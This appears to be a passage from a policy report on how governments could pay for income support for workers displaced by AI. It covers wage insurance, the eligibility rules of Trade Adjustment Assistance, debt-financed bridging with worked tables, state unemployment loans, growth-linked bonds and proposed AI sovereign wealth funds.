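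Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation might not hold for a much larger programme. They found similar effects in places with high and low unemployment, which is somewhat reassuring, but too few people were eligible to show what would happen if many recipients competed for the same jobs. A Canadian trial they review had only modest effects. It offered to cover 75 percent of people's wage loss for two years if they found full-time work within 26 weeks, and its evaluators concluded that the main obstacle was finding a suitable job in time.

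Wage insurance pays nothing to people who find no work, so if jobs disappeared it would cost less but would also stop providing income support. In the permanent-displacement scenario of Dynan and colleagues, the unemployment rate rises by 2 percentage points, while the share of adults working or looking for work falls by 4 points. Wage insurance would not help anyone who had stopped looking. It would also do little for people in their early twenties, who have a low previous wage or none. The evidence for it comes from workers around 50.

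### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Congress limited TAA to people whose job losses had a particular cause, and Leibenluft considers this one of the main reasons it failed. Officials put more effort into screening out ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones, and even successful applicants often waited months or years for help. Hyman and colleagues report that investigators could subpoena company records but still needed wide discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. Hyman's earlier study worked only because investigators' approval rates differed so much that similar groups of workers could get different decisions depending on who handled their case.

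AI would make the test harder to apply. Customs records what is imported and when, but nobody keeps a comparable record of the tasks a company has handed to software. A firm may also cut staff because a rival has adopted AI, or because it expects to adopt AI itself. According to the labour law blog OnLabor, New York is the first state to require employers to disclose when AI automation causes a mass layoff. The rule relies on what employers choose to report, and some may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, while others may avoid mentioning it.

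President Nixon proposed in 1973 to phase out TAA and pay more generous unemployment benefits to everyone. *Why U.S. Policymakers Should Renew TAA (For Everyone)* (2022), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, similarly called for dropping the trade requirement. Leibenluft would give every displaced worker better basic support and add targeted help only where AI does unusual harm. Otherwise, a well-paid worker replaced by AI could receive far more than a low-paid worker who lost a job for some other reason. A universal programme would cost more, however, because it would also cover ordinary layoffs, including the many that come with a recession.

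Leibenluft also recommends a fixed deadline for approving help after a layoff, and automatic eligibility for workers in high-risk occupations if the programme is not universal. Other trade programmes had delays too. Officials took more than three years to begin paying out a fund for areas hurt by the North American Free Trade Agreement. Spending should grow with the number of people displaced, and Leibenluft suggests a trust fund like the one in the 1974 law, possibly paid for by taxes on those who profit most from AI. Congress should not use the programme to bargain over other legislation, as it did with TAA. In the 1980s, states had to apply every year for money to run TAA, so they could not build up a permanent staff.

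Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses does not justify delay. TAA's first years support that argument, since workers waited until 1969 for help that Congress had promised in 1962.

Even without a test of what caused the layoff, a programme for laid-off workers would leave out young people who never get a first job. TAA required at least 26 weeks' work at the affected firm in the year before the layoff, and a universal programme for laid-off workers would also need some record of past employment.

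## Can governments borrow until the revenue arrives?

Governments have borrowed for centuries to pay for wars and recessions, and they could also borrow to pay for income support until automation tax revenue arrives. The main risk is that the revenue meant to repay the debt never comes.

### Why economists favour borrowing for temporary costs

The standard case for borrowing comes from the economist Robert Barro, who argued in *On the Determination of the Public Debt* (1979) that a government should keep tax rates steady and let its deficit rise and fall with temporary costs such as wars. Economists call this *tax smoothing*. Taxes discourage some work and investment, and the damage grows roughly with the square of the tax rate. A rate of 20 percent one year and 30 percent the next does damage proportional to 20² + 30², or 1,300. A steady 25 percent raises about the same money but does damage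 proportional to 25² + 25², or 1,250.

In the $600 billion example, a government that refused to borrow would need an extra $150 billion in each of the first three years, while wages were falling. Suppose it borrowed at 4 percent instead, and new revenue stopped rising once it matched the costs in year six. A permanent tax increase of about $22 billion a year, starting in year one, would pay for the whole gap.

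The benefit of smoothing is small in this case, since $150 billion is less than half a percent of American GDP. It would be much larger if AI displaced 10 percent of the workforce, as in the RAND study's transitional case. Covering the $850 billion a year in that case without borrowing would require raising federal revenue by about 16 percent at once.

Borrowing also lets a country share later gains from automation with the people who lose their jobs first. A displaced claims processor cannot borrow against the higher national income of the 2030s, but the government can. Whether the people who gain from automation pay for the support depends on which tax repays the debt. If Congress used payroll taxes, the remaining workers would pay and shareholders would mostly keep their gains.

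Tax smoothing does not make support free. In later work, Barro states the limit as a budget constraint:

present value of all future taxes = present value of all future spending + debt today

Borrowing to pay for spending other than interest delays taxes without reducing their present value, which is what future sums are worth now after allowing for interest. At 4 percent interest, for example, $104 next year is worth $100 today. If the added cost of income support is permanent, smoothing taxes over time therefore means raising them immediately.

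Early in a gap, a government has to set taxes without knowing when, or whether, the new revenue will arrive. Suppose it thinks revenue is equally likely to catch up in year six and then stop rising, or never to come at all. It would need $22 billion a year in extra taxes in the first case and $150 billion in the second. Barro's rule is to set tax rates that the government does not expect to change, so it would start at about $86 billion and adjust once the outcome is clear. The usual argument for borrowing therefore supports paying more than half of the first year's cost from taxes.

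Martin Feldstein, in *Debt and Taxes in the Theory of Public Finance*, objected that economists who favour debt for temporary spending overlook its effect on investment. Savings that go into government bonds are not available for machines and buildings, and taxes on investment income may already have left the country with too few of both. This objection has more force during an investment boom, when companies have many uses for the same savings.

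### The $600 billion example with interest

The table adds 4 percent interest to the example and shows amounts in billions of dollars. Each year's debt is the previous year's debt plus interest, plus the current year's shortfall or minus the current year's surplus. The last column assumes that new revenue stops rising at $150 billion.

| Year | Shortfall (surplus if negative) | Interest | Debt if revenue keeps rising | Debt if revenue stops at 150 |
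|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 6 | 306 | 306 |
| 3 | 150 | 12 | 468 | 468 |
| 4 | 100 | 19 | 587 | 587 |
| 5 | 50 | 23 | 660 | 660 |
| 6 | 0 | 26 | 687 | 687 |
| 7 | −50 | 27 | 664 | 714 |
| 8 | −100 | 27 | 591 | 743 |
| 9 | −150 | 24 | 465 | 773 |
| 10 | −200 | 19 | 283 | 804 |
| 11 | −250 | 11 | 44 | 836 |
| 12 | −300 | 2 | 0 | 869 |

If revenue keeps rising, the debt peaks at $687 billion in year six and the government finishes repaying it in year twelve, after paying about $196 billion in interest. If revenue stops rising at $150 billion, it covers the cost of support but none of the interest. The debt then grows by 4 percent a year and reaches about $1.2 trillion in year twenty. The federal fund for miners with black lung disease had a similar problem when its coal tax could not cover its debts.

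The federal government runs a deficit every year, so "repaid" here means that federal debt is no higher than it would have been without the displacement. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Peak debt (billions of dollars) | Year of peak | Year repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 687 | 6 | 12 |
| Interest at 2 percent | 642 | 6 | 11 |
| Interest at 5 percent | 710 | 6 | 12 |
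| Revenue starts after five years instead of three | 1,074 | 8 | 15 |
| Revenue rises by 25 a year instead of 50 | 1,042 | 10 | 19 |
| Revenue levels off at 200 a year | 687 | 6 | 27 |

The interest rate on the new borrowing matters little. A two-year delay in revenue adds far more to the debt than an extra percentage point of interest does, and a low ceiling on revenue can more than double the time needed to repay it.

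### The debt formula and the American starting point

Economists judge whether a debt is manageable by comparing it with GDP, because a larger economy can service a larger debt. The ratio changes each year according to a simple formula:

*next year's ratio* = *d* × (1 + *i*) ÷ (1 + *g*) + *p*

Here *d* is this year's debt as a share of GDP, *i* is the average interest rate on the debt, *g* is the growth rate of GDP including inflation, and *p* is next year's primary deficit (the deficit before interest) as a share of GDP. If the interest and growth rates are equal, the debt ratio rises by exactly the primary deficit. If the growth rate is higher than the interest rate, a government can run a small primary deficit forever without raising the debt ratio.

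At the end of fiscal 2026, outside investors held $32.3 trillion of federal debt, or 100 percent of GDP, according to *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (Committee for Responsible Federal Budget, 2026). The ratio has been higher only in 1945 and 1946. (The $40 trillion total given earlier includes what the government owes its own trust funds.) The committee, which campaigns for lower deficits, puts the deficit at 6.2 percent of GDP and interest at 3.4 percent, which leaves a primary deficit of 2.8 percent. *The budget deficit swells, while the cost of debt rises* (Peck, 2026) reports that net interest came to $1.052 trillion, more than the government spent on defence.

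These figures imply an average interest rate of about 3.4 percent. If GDP grows 4 percent a year including inflation, the formula gives a debt-to-GDP ratio of 102.2 percent next year and about 109 percent in 2030. CBO projects 108 percent in 2030 and 129 percent in 2040, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*. For 2036, CBO projects 120 percent. It made these projections before the Supreme Court struck down many of the new tariffs, so they overstate revenue.

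The path to 175 percent in 2056 is steeper because interest rates exceed growth rates by a widening margin, and Auerbach and Gale warn that this could lead to explosive growth in the debt. Those projections also assume that Congress lets temporary tax cuts expire. If it extends them and maintains government services, the ratio reaches 211 percent (Auerbach and Gale 2026, *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*).

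The example's peak debt of $687 billion is about 2 percent of today's GDP, roughly as much as the federal debt-to-GDP ratio already rises in a single year. The federal government could borrow that much without noticeably changing its debt outlook. But if automation displaced 10 percent of the workforce and revenue grew in proportion, the debt would peak at about $3.9 trillion, or 12 percent of today's GDP, on top of the rise CBO already expects.

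The government would have no surplus from which to repay the borrowing. Riedl expects a deficit of $4.4 trillion in 2036 under current policies and calculates that balancing the budget through growth alone would require labour productivity to grow by about 5.5 percent a year permanently, compared with 1.5 percent now. Governments have brought interest costs down before. When these costs last approached this level, around 1990, President George H. W. Bush agreed to raise taxes, and Congress and the Clinton administration later raised taxes again and cut spending. Peck sees little willingness in either party to do that now. Pringle reports that the deficit for October 2026 was $409 billion, $125 billion more than a year earlier, although one month is a poor guide to a whole year.

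### Why an AI boom could raise interest rates

Faster growth lowers the debt ratio, but it may come with higher interest rates, because companies need savings to build data centres and people who feel richer spend more and save less. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article, *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) reports that the five largest investors in AI data centres spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend close to $1 trillion a year by 2027. Spending from stock-market gains adds another half to one percent of GDP a year to demand.

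Some officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, expect AI to push interest rates up. In The Star's *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026), Fed governor Michael Barr said the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for cutting rates. Vice-chair Philip Jefferson said lasting gains in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, at least temporarily. The neutral rate is the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

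An increase of one percentage point in interest rates would cost about $320 billion a year once it applied to the whole debt, more than twice the worst year of the example. Riedl estimates that an increase of 0.4 points would cost $240 billion a year by 2036. Harris and colleagues also include higher interest rates among five forces they expect to offset part of the budget gains from AI. During an AI boom, higher rates on existing debt would therefore cost a government far more than interest on what it borrowed for income support.

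Timing makes this worse. The Minneapolis Fed economist Alisdair McKay told Horwich that AI has so far added more to demand than to what the economy can produce. That would raise *i* some years before *g*, while displaced workers need support. The government would pay the higher rate on existing debt only as it replaced old bonds, but roughly a third of its debt falls due within a year.

The evidence that AI raises interest rates is not solid, though. Horwich notes that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 because spending on housing fell as spending on data centres rose. The Brookings study *Can fiscal, AI, or monetary news explain the rise in r\*?* examined how markets moved around news events and found that estimates of the neutral rate fell overall around major AI model releases, even though the rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020.

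In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, while the interest rate on safe debt falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. These figures come from Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a blog post that quotes the paper. If Maresca is right, ordinary government borrowing would be very cheap just when job losses were greatest, which would also strengthen the case for borrowing to buy shares.

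Borrowing is expensive for now. The yield on ten-year federal bonds reached 4.8 percent in 2026, the highest since 2023, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget.

### How state unemployment funds borrow

American states already borrow to pay benefits, under rules that fix the repayment in advance. Each state deposits employers' unemployment taxes in an account at the U.S. Treasury and pays benefits from it. States are meant to save in good years, but federal law sets no minimum balance. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026), 18 states had the recommended reserve at the start of 2026, down from 31 before the pandemic. That reserve is enough to pay a year of benefits at the average level of the three most expensive recent years.

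When the account runs out of money, the state can borrow from the federal government without a new law. Interest accrues daily, but a state in good financial standing pays none if it borrows after 1 January and repays by 30 September.

The repayment trigger works through a separate federal tax on employers. They owe 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's wages, less a credit of 5.4 points, which leaves $42 a worker. If a state has had a loan on 1 January two years in a row and still owes money on 10 November of the second year, the credit shrinks by 0.3 points, which adds $21 a worker to the tax. The credit shrinks by another 0.3 points each year until the state repays, and the extra tax goes towards the loan.

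After the 2008 recession, state debts to the Treasury rose above $40 billion, and eight states also borrowed from private lenders. The table shows what states owed at the end of selected years, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Federal loans | Private loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| 2015 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| 2017 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 2019 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2020 | 45.5 | 0 |
| 2021 | 39.9 | 0 |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 2.4 |
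| 2025 | 21.4 | 1.9 |

By 2018, states had almost repaid their federal loans from the recession that began about a decade earlier. California was one of the last still in debt. In *Stalemate weakens fund for jobless benefits*, the Center for Jobs and the Economy expected the extra federal tax on employers to erase the state's debt that year.

Many states repaid their federal loans partly by cutting benefits. Until 2011, every state offered up to 26 weeks of benefits. Several then shortened the limit, including Michigan, Missouri, South Carolina, Florida and Georgia. North Carolina, which owed about $2.5 billion, made the deepest cuts in 2013. It lowered its maximum payment from $535 to $350 a week and its limit from 26 weeks to between 12 and 20, depending on the unemployment rate. The most a worker could draw fell from $13,910 to $7,000. The state had paid off its federal loans two years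 later but kept the shorter limit, so its benefits can still stop after 12 weeks.

If states used unemployment insurance to support workers displaced by automation, a state that borrowed in the first year of a revenue gap could be cutting benefits by the third or fourth, while the same people were still out of work. Debt held benefits down in New York, which froze its maximum weekly benefit at $504 until its unemployment insurance fund recovered. In 2025 the state paid off its loan of nearly $7 billion from its own budget, and the maximum rose to $869. Governor Hochul said the payment would allow higher benefits, according to South Shore Press' *Hochul Announces New York State Pays Off Multi-Billion Dollar Unemployment Insurance*.

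During the pandemic, states borrowed a total of $111 billion, some of it repeatedly, and their debt peaked at $54.7 billion in April 2021. Most of them repaid faster than after 2008 because Congress gave them money. *Bill would require states to use future federal funds*, from the conservative think tank AEI, reports that 23 states put $7.6 billion from one relief law into their unemployment funds, and 26 states put in $19.2 billion from another. The federal government had borrowed that money, so much of the debt moved from the states to the federal government.

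Of the 22 states that borrowed, only California has not repaid, according to CalTax (2026), a taxpayers' association. It owed $21.4 billion at the start of 2026, was due to pay $628 million in interest for the previous fiscal year, and expects to owe about $22 billion by the end of 2026. Melhorn (2025) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, notes that employers there pay $126 a worker in federal unemployment tax, three times the normal amount. The increase raises roughly $1.2 billion a year across the state's 14.7 million covered workers, but the debt has barely changed because the state's own tax does not cover its benefits.

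The trigger has another weakness when automation causes the job losses, because employers pay the tax per worker. If the firm that replaced 385 workers with a $100 million system were in California, its federal unemployment tax would fall by about $48,500 a year, and the firms that kept their staff would repay the loan.

### What the pandemic showed about speed and scale

The United States has already borrowed more for income support than it would need to under most forecasts of job displacement. In late March 2020, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, opened them to self-employed people and sent $1,200 to most adults. The first $1,200 payments arrived about two weeks later. The deficit reached $3.1 trillion that fiscal year and, according to Treasury figures cited by Reuters, $2.77 trillion in fiscal 2021. The worst year of the $600 billion example would require borrowing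 equal to about 5 percent of the 2021 deficit, and displacement of 10 percent of the workforce would require less than a third of it.

In 2020, the United States found it harder to deliver unemployment benefits than to borrow the money for them. Congress chose a flat $600 weekly supplement because many state computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each worker's wage, so most recipients received more than they had earned. Some waited months for their first payment. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion of unemployment benefits. A government that expects automation to displace workers could set up a payment system in advance, which Congress had no time to do.

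The pandemic is a weaker test of whether governments can repay what they borrow. Unemployment fell from nearly 15 percent in April 2020 to under 4 percent two years later, and wage taxes recovered with it, but workers whose jobs software has taken over may have no jobs to return to. For most of 2020, the US government could also borrow for ten years at under 1 percent. It has never repaid that money and now has to refinance it at much higher rates. At the current average rate on federal debt of about 3.4 percent, the 2021 deficit alone costs about $94 billion a year in interest. Total interest was about $350 billion a year from 2018 to 2021, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, and has since more than tripled.

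### Who cannot borrow

Almost every American state must balance its operating budget, so a state that loses income tax has to raise other taxes or cut spending within a year or two. Unemployment loans cover only unemployment benefits. If New Jersey lost the income tax on thousands of claims processors, it could not borrow to keep its schools open until AI profits recovered. The federal government would therefore have to do the bridge borrowing and pass the money to the states as grants or loans.

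Other countries would borrow on worse terms. Debt is above 100 percent of output in most rich economies, according to Reuters' *What AI windfall?* (2026). In Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*, an economist at Barclays warned that in a recession markets could become nervous about public debt before the AI boom arrived. Poorer countries that borrow in dollars face an extra danger because their debt grows in local currency whenever that currency falls against the dollar.

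Countries that miss the AI boom could still face higher interest rates because of it. Silicon Continent's *r without g*, an essay on the European economy, estimates that rates would rise by 1.18 percentage points if AI reversed the decline in productivity growth since 1950. Capital moves freely between rich countries, so rates would rise in Europe even if European firms did not become more productive. By the debt formula, if a country had debt at 100 percent of GDP and no extra growth, its debt ratio would rise by more than one percentage point a year.

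Even a country with excellent credit can't rely on automation tax revenue to repay its debt if another country collects most of that revenue. Denmark could borrow easily to support insurance staff displaced by American AI services, but the tax revenue will mostly go to the U.S. Treasury, so Denmark would need some other tax to repay the debt.

### Bonds that pay more when the economy grows

With an ordinary bond, the government bears all the risk that growth will be lower than expected. Some economists have proposed debt whose payments rise and fall with GDP, so that lenders share that risk. Suppose the government owed $687 billion at an interest rate equal to GDP growth, including inflation. It would pay about $14 billion a year if GDP grew 2 percent and about $48 billion if GDP grew 7 percent. Because *i* would equal *g* in the debt formula, this debt could never grow faster than the economy,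 however wrong the forecasts were.

In *Optimal Debt Management*, Barro (1995) found that the best government debt in a simple model is a bond that pays a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum forever. In more general cases, the payments should also depend on total consumption and government spending. A bond of this second kind could pay lenders less in years when support costs were high and more once households had become richer. Dynan and colleagues make the related point that uncertainty about AI favours policies that hold up in different scenarios.

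Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, has argued since the 1990s that governments should sell claims on national income. He and Mark Kamstra later proposed a security called a trill, which would pay one trillionth of GDP every year. An American trill would now pay about $32 a year. Investors who wanted a 6 percent return and expected GDP to grow by 4 percent a year would pay about $1,600 for one. Raising $687 billion this way would cost the government about $14 billion in the first year, half as much as interest at 4 percent, but the payments would double in about 18 years and never end.

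No large rich country has tried this on a big scale. The record comes mainly from governments that added growth-linked payments to sweeten a debt restructuring:

- Argentina issued securities in 2005 that paid out when growth passed a set level. They paid billions of dollars in the following years. For 2013 the government switched to a new method of measuring GDP, which put growth just below the level that required a payment. Investors sued in London, and in 2023 a judge ordered Argentina to pay them about €1.3 billion.
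- Greece issued similar securities in 2012, but its economy stayed so far below the required size that holders received nothing for years.
- Ukraine's securities, from 2015, paid out on a single year's growth. Its economy shrank by almost 30 percent in 2022 after the Russian invasion and grew by about 5 percent in 2023. That rebound triggered a payment of more than $600 million, and Ukraine defaulted on it in 2025.

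These cases involve governments in deep financial trouble, so they are poor evidence of what the United States or Germany would pay. But the Argentine and Ukrainian disputes suggest that a contract would need an independent statistics agency and a payment rule based on the level of GDP over several years.

Growth-linked bonds protect the government if automation disappoints and GDP stagnates, but not if GDP soars and the gains go to shareholders who owe little tax, because the payments would then rise while revenue did not. Lenders might also want a high return. In Maresca's model, investors demand a very large premium for holding shares, and they would probably expect a similar one for other assets whose income depends on growth, while ordinary bonds would cost the government almost nothing. A bond tied to corporate tax receipts instead of GDP would match the risk more closely, but Congress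 could then reduce what it owed lenders by cutting the corporate tax.

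## Could a sovereign wealth fund pay out in time?

A sovereign wealth fund brings in more money for a government when companies do well, whereas a growth-linked bond requires the government to pay more when the economy grows. The government would first have to acquire AI shares, but the fund could then help pay for income support as soon as workers lost their jobs, without waiting for taxable profits.

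### How large the fund would have to be

A fund collects dividends and interest, and its assets usually rise in price over time. Its *payout rule* fixes what share of the fund the government may spend each year. A fund that earns 5 percent a year above inflation and pays out 5 percent keeps its purchasing power and can pay forever. A payout of 3 percent leaves a margin for long stretches of poor returns. The size a government needs is:

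*fund needed* = *annual payments* ÷ *payout rate*

The $600 billion example costs $150 billion a year, made up of $90 billion in support for 3 million people and $60 billion in lost tax.

| Annual payments | What they cover | Fund at 5 percent | Fund at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | Support for 3 million people | $1.8 trillion | $3 trillion |
| $150 billion | The same support and the lost tax | $3 trillion | $5 trillion |
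| $850 billion | Support and lost tax if AI displaces 10 percent of the workforce | $17 trillion | $28 trillion |

A payout rule preserves the fund, but covering a timing gap doesn't require that. If the government could also spend the principal, a fund of about $530 billion earning 5 percent a year would cover the whole shortfall in the example. Chile has a fund of this kind, filled from copper revenue. It held about $20 billion at the end of 2008, and the government spent about $9 billion of it during the 2009 recession.

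Spending the fund works only if the gap closes before the money runs out. If automation revenue levelled off at $100 billion a year, the $530 billion would be gone after five years and the government would still be short $50 billion a year. A $3 trillion fund would keep paying whether or not the gap closed, but it would cost almost six times as much to build.

### How long Norway and Alaska took

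Norway and Alaska built their funds from oil, and both took longer than a displaced worker could wait.

| | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale oil production begins | 1971 | 1977 |
| Law or amendment creating the fund | 1990 | 1976 |
| First deposit | 1996 | 1977 |
| First dividend to residents | None | 1982 |
| Payout rule | About 3 percent of the fund a year | About 5 percent of its average value over five years |
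| Size | Roughly $2 trillion | $91 billion |
| Size per resident | About $360,000 | About $123,000 |

Norway's fund stayed empty for its first six years because it received only budget surpluses, and at first there were none. The state then put in more than it took out every year until 2016. In 2001 the government adopted a rule of spending about 4 percent of the fund a year, its expected return after inflation, and in 2017 it cut the rate to 3 percent. The rule applies on average, so ministers can take more in a recession and less in a boom. The money goes into the state budget rather than directly to residents.

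Alaska's legislature set the first dividend at $1,000. The next one depended on the fund's earnings and came to $386. Payments have since varied widely, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Schena (2026), who studies sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University, writes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that the state sets this year's dividend at $1,200. Schena adds that Alaska also uses the fund to support its budget when oil prices fall. Dividends now make up only about a fifth of the state's withdrawals, so residents compete with schools and roads for the money.

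The $3 trillion fund in the example would hold roughly $8,800 per American, much less than Norway's or Alaska's fund holds per resident. Norway and Alaska also had oil income to save, while the United States has a deficit of $2 trillion a year.

### Saved taxes and borrowed money

If Congress raised taxes by $100 billion a year and invested the money at 5 percent, the fund would reach $3 trillion after about 19 years. To reach it in five years, Congress would have to raise taxes by about $543 billion a year, more than three times the $150 billion a year needed to cover the income support and lost tax revenue directly.

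Borrowing would be faster. The Treasury could sell bonds, buy shares and keep the difference between the return and the interest. Dynan and colleagues call this a "leveraged bet" on business capital and compare it to what Japan has done over the past few decades.

Chien, Du and Lustig (2025) treat Japan's government, central bank and public pension fund as one investor. The pension fund keeps about half its money in shares, much of it abroad, and the central bank bought funds of Japanese shares between 2010 and 2024. The public sector financed these holdings largely with debt and bank deposits that cost it almost nothing. The investments made money because share prices rose and the yen fell, which made the foreign assets worth more in yen. This also depended on interest rates staying near zero, and Japan's central bank began to raise them in 2024.

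The United States pays much more to borrow. If it borrowed $3 trillion at 4 percent and paid out 5 percent, interest would take up $120 billion of the $150 billion payout. If shares returned 7 percent, it would need to borrow $5 trillion to have $150 billion left after interest. That would add about 15 percent to the debt held by outside investors, and the fund would lose $1.25 trillion if share prices fell by a quarter. Dynan and colleagues also warn that if budget forecasts counted the expected return on shares without allowing for the risk, the budget would look healthier than it was, and Congress might spend the difference.

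A government could avoid both problems if companies handed over the shares. Germany's coal industry did something similar when it put its assets into a foundation, RAG, to pay for the permanent costs of closed mines. Companies can also promise a share of later gains through warrants or windfall clauses, but these bring in little or nothing at the start.

### Sanders's plan to take half the shares

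In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders published the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would fill a fund in one step. It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in newly issued shares, that would give the Treasury half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund and receive nothing for them. An investor who had owned 2 percent of the company would then own 1 percent.

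The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. Companies such as Microsoft or Google would have to separate their AI businesses from the rest, so that the public took half of the AI business only. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the split and the tax would be due within 90 days of enactment. That deadline looks optimistic, since the telephone company AT&T took two years to break up after agreeing to do so.

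Sanders's office put the fund's value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5 percent payout would be $350 billion a year, a little over $1,000 per American and more than twice the annual cost of the $600 billion example. In theory, this is the only proposal large enough to cover the gap at once.

The fund's cash is much less certain than its shares. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, but a separate law would have to release the money, and no payout may require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Large American companies pay out a little over 1 percent of their market value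 in dividends each year. At 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $200 a person.

With half the votes, the fund could press companies to pay higher dividends. But every shareholder receives the same dividend per share, so for the fund to get $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, more than Goldman Sachs forecasts for all American AI spending in 2026. Young AI companies would have to borrow or stop building to pay that much. The government could borrow the $350 billion with the shares as backing, but that would be bridge borrowing again.

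A fund that could sell a few percent of its shares each year would not have this problem. The ban on selling protects public control of the companies, the bill's other aim, but it reduces the income support the fund can provide in the early years.

The bill had no number in June, and Roll Call considered it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. Schena, however, cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to such a fund.

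### Smaller stakes from OpenAI, the Trump administration and Britain

AI companies have also proposed funds, with far smaller contributions. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has also listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas.

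In July, reports emerged that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give the same percentage to a fund modelled on Alaska's. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round in March, 5 percent was worth about $42.6 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would provide $2.1 billion, or about $6 for each American. The same money would give about 71,000 displaced workers $30,000 each.

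Adding stakes in other companies would help, but not enough. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026, so a 5 percent stake would have been worth about $87 billion. Together the two stakes would support about 217,000 people, or 7 percent of the 3 million in the example. The companies would have to be worth $60 trillion in total for 5 percent stakes to produce a $3 trillion fund.

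The talks were at a very early stage in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and neither side had announced an agreement by early December. In August, OpenAI gave grants to 14 independent projects on sharing the gains from AI and adapting to it, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

President Trump first raised the idea of a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Schena reports little progress on it. Federal agencies have instead bought stakes in individual companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel, through 30 deals worth $27 billion. The income returns to the government with no assigned use, and Schena knows of no rule that would direct it to people who lose work to AI. In June Trump told reporters that AI companies could give "pieces" to the public, and Vice President Vance indicated support for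 owning AI shares. The administration's allies, at least, are not united behind the idea. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

Britain pumped large amounts of North Sea oil from the 1970s and spent the revenue as it came in, so it has no equivalent of Norway's fund. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank in London, proposed in 2018 that the state build a citizens' fund of £186 billion over about a decade and pay each person £10,000 at age 25. The Labour Party later proposed that large companies transfer up to 10 percent of their shares to funds for their workers, with the state taking the dividends above £500 a worker. Labour lost the 2019 election, and no British government has adopted either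 plan. Britain does have a National Wealth Fund, which finances projects such as clean energy, and a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, but neither pays money to residents.

### Would AI shares rise when AI displaces workers?

The case for holding AI shares rather than other assets is that they hedge against automation job losses. If AI replaces many workers, the companies that sell it should earn more and their shares should rise, so the fund grows when the government needs the money. If AI disappoints, the shares fall, but fewer people need support.

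Whether the hedge works depends on who keeps the money that employers save on wages, for example when an insurer replaces its claims processors with an AI system.

| Who keeps the saving | Fund that owns only AI companies | Fund that owns the whole stock market |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company, by charging a high price | Large gain | Smaller gain |
| The insurer, because AI companies compete on price | No gain | Gain |
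| Policyholders, because insurers compete too | No gain | No gain |

Competition among AI companies is therefore the main threat to a fund that owns only their shares. Cheaper AI would also displace workers faster, because more employers could afford it, so the fund could stagnate just as support costs peaked. Price and Suresh modelled how tax revenue would change if AI were sold at cost, and the same reasoning applies to share prices. A fund that held shares across the whole market would be safer, though it would gain less if a few AI companies kept most of the profit.

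The price a government pays for shares also matters, because it already reflects investors' high expectations for AI. If displacement happens at the pace they expect, shares bought today would earn only a normal return, and the fund would earn more only if AI did better than forecast. A fund that received its shares free would not face this problem. Buying early would help, but Dynan and colleagues note that much of the growth in AI wealth happens before companies list their shares. An investor who first bought Anthropic at its listing paid a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Investing before a listing would mean making venture-capital bets with public money, and some of those bets would fail conspicuously.

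Anthropic's share price moved far too quickly in late 2026 to track displacement. The company sold shares at $83 on 19 November, and they closed 17 percent higher that day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week they were below $83, Terrats reports in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), but by 4 December another Fortune article put them about 45 percent above that price. A 5 percent stake would have been worth less than $75 billion in late November and about $108 billion in early December, while the number of displaced workers did not change by a comparable amount.

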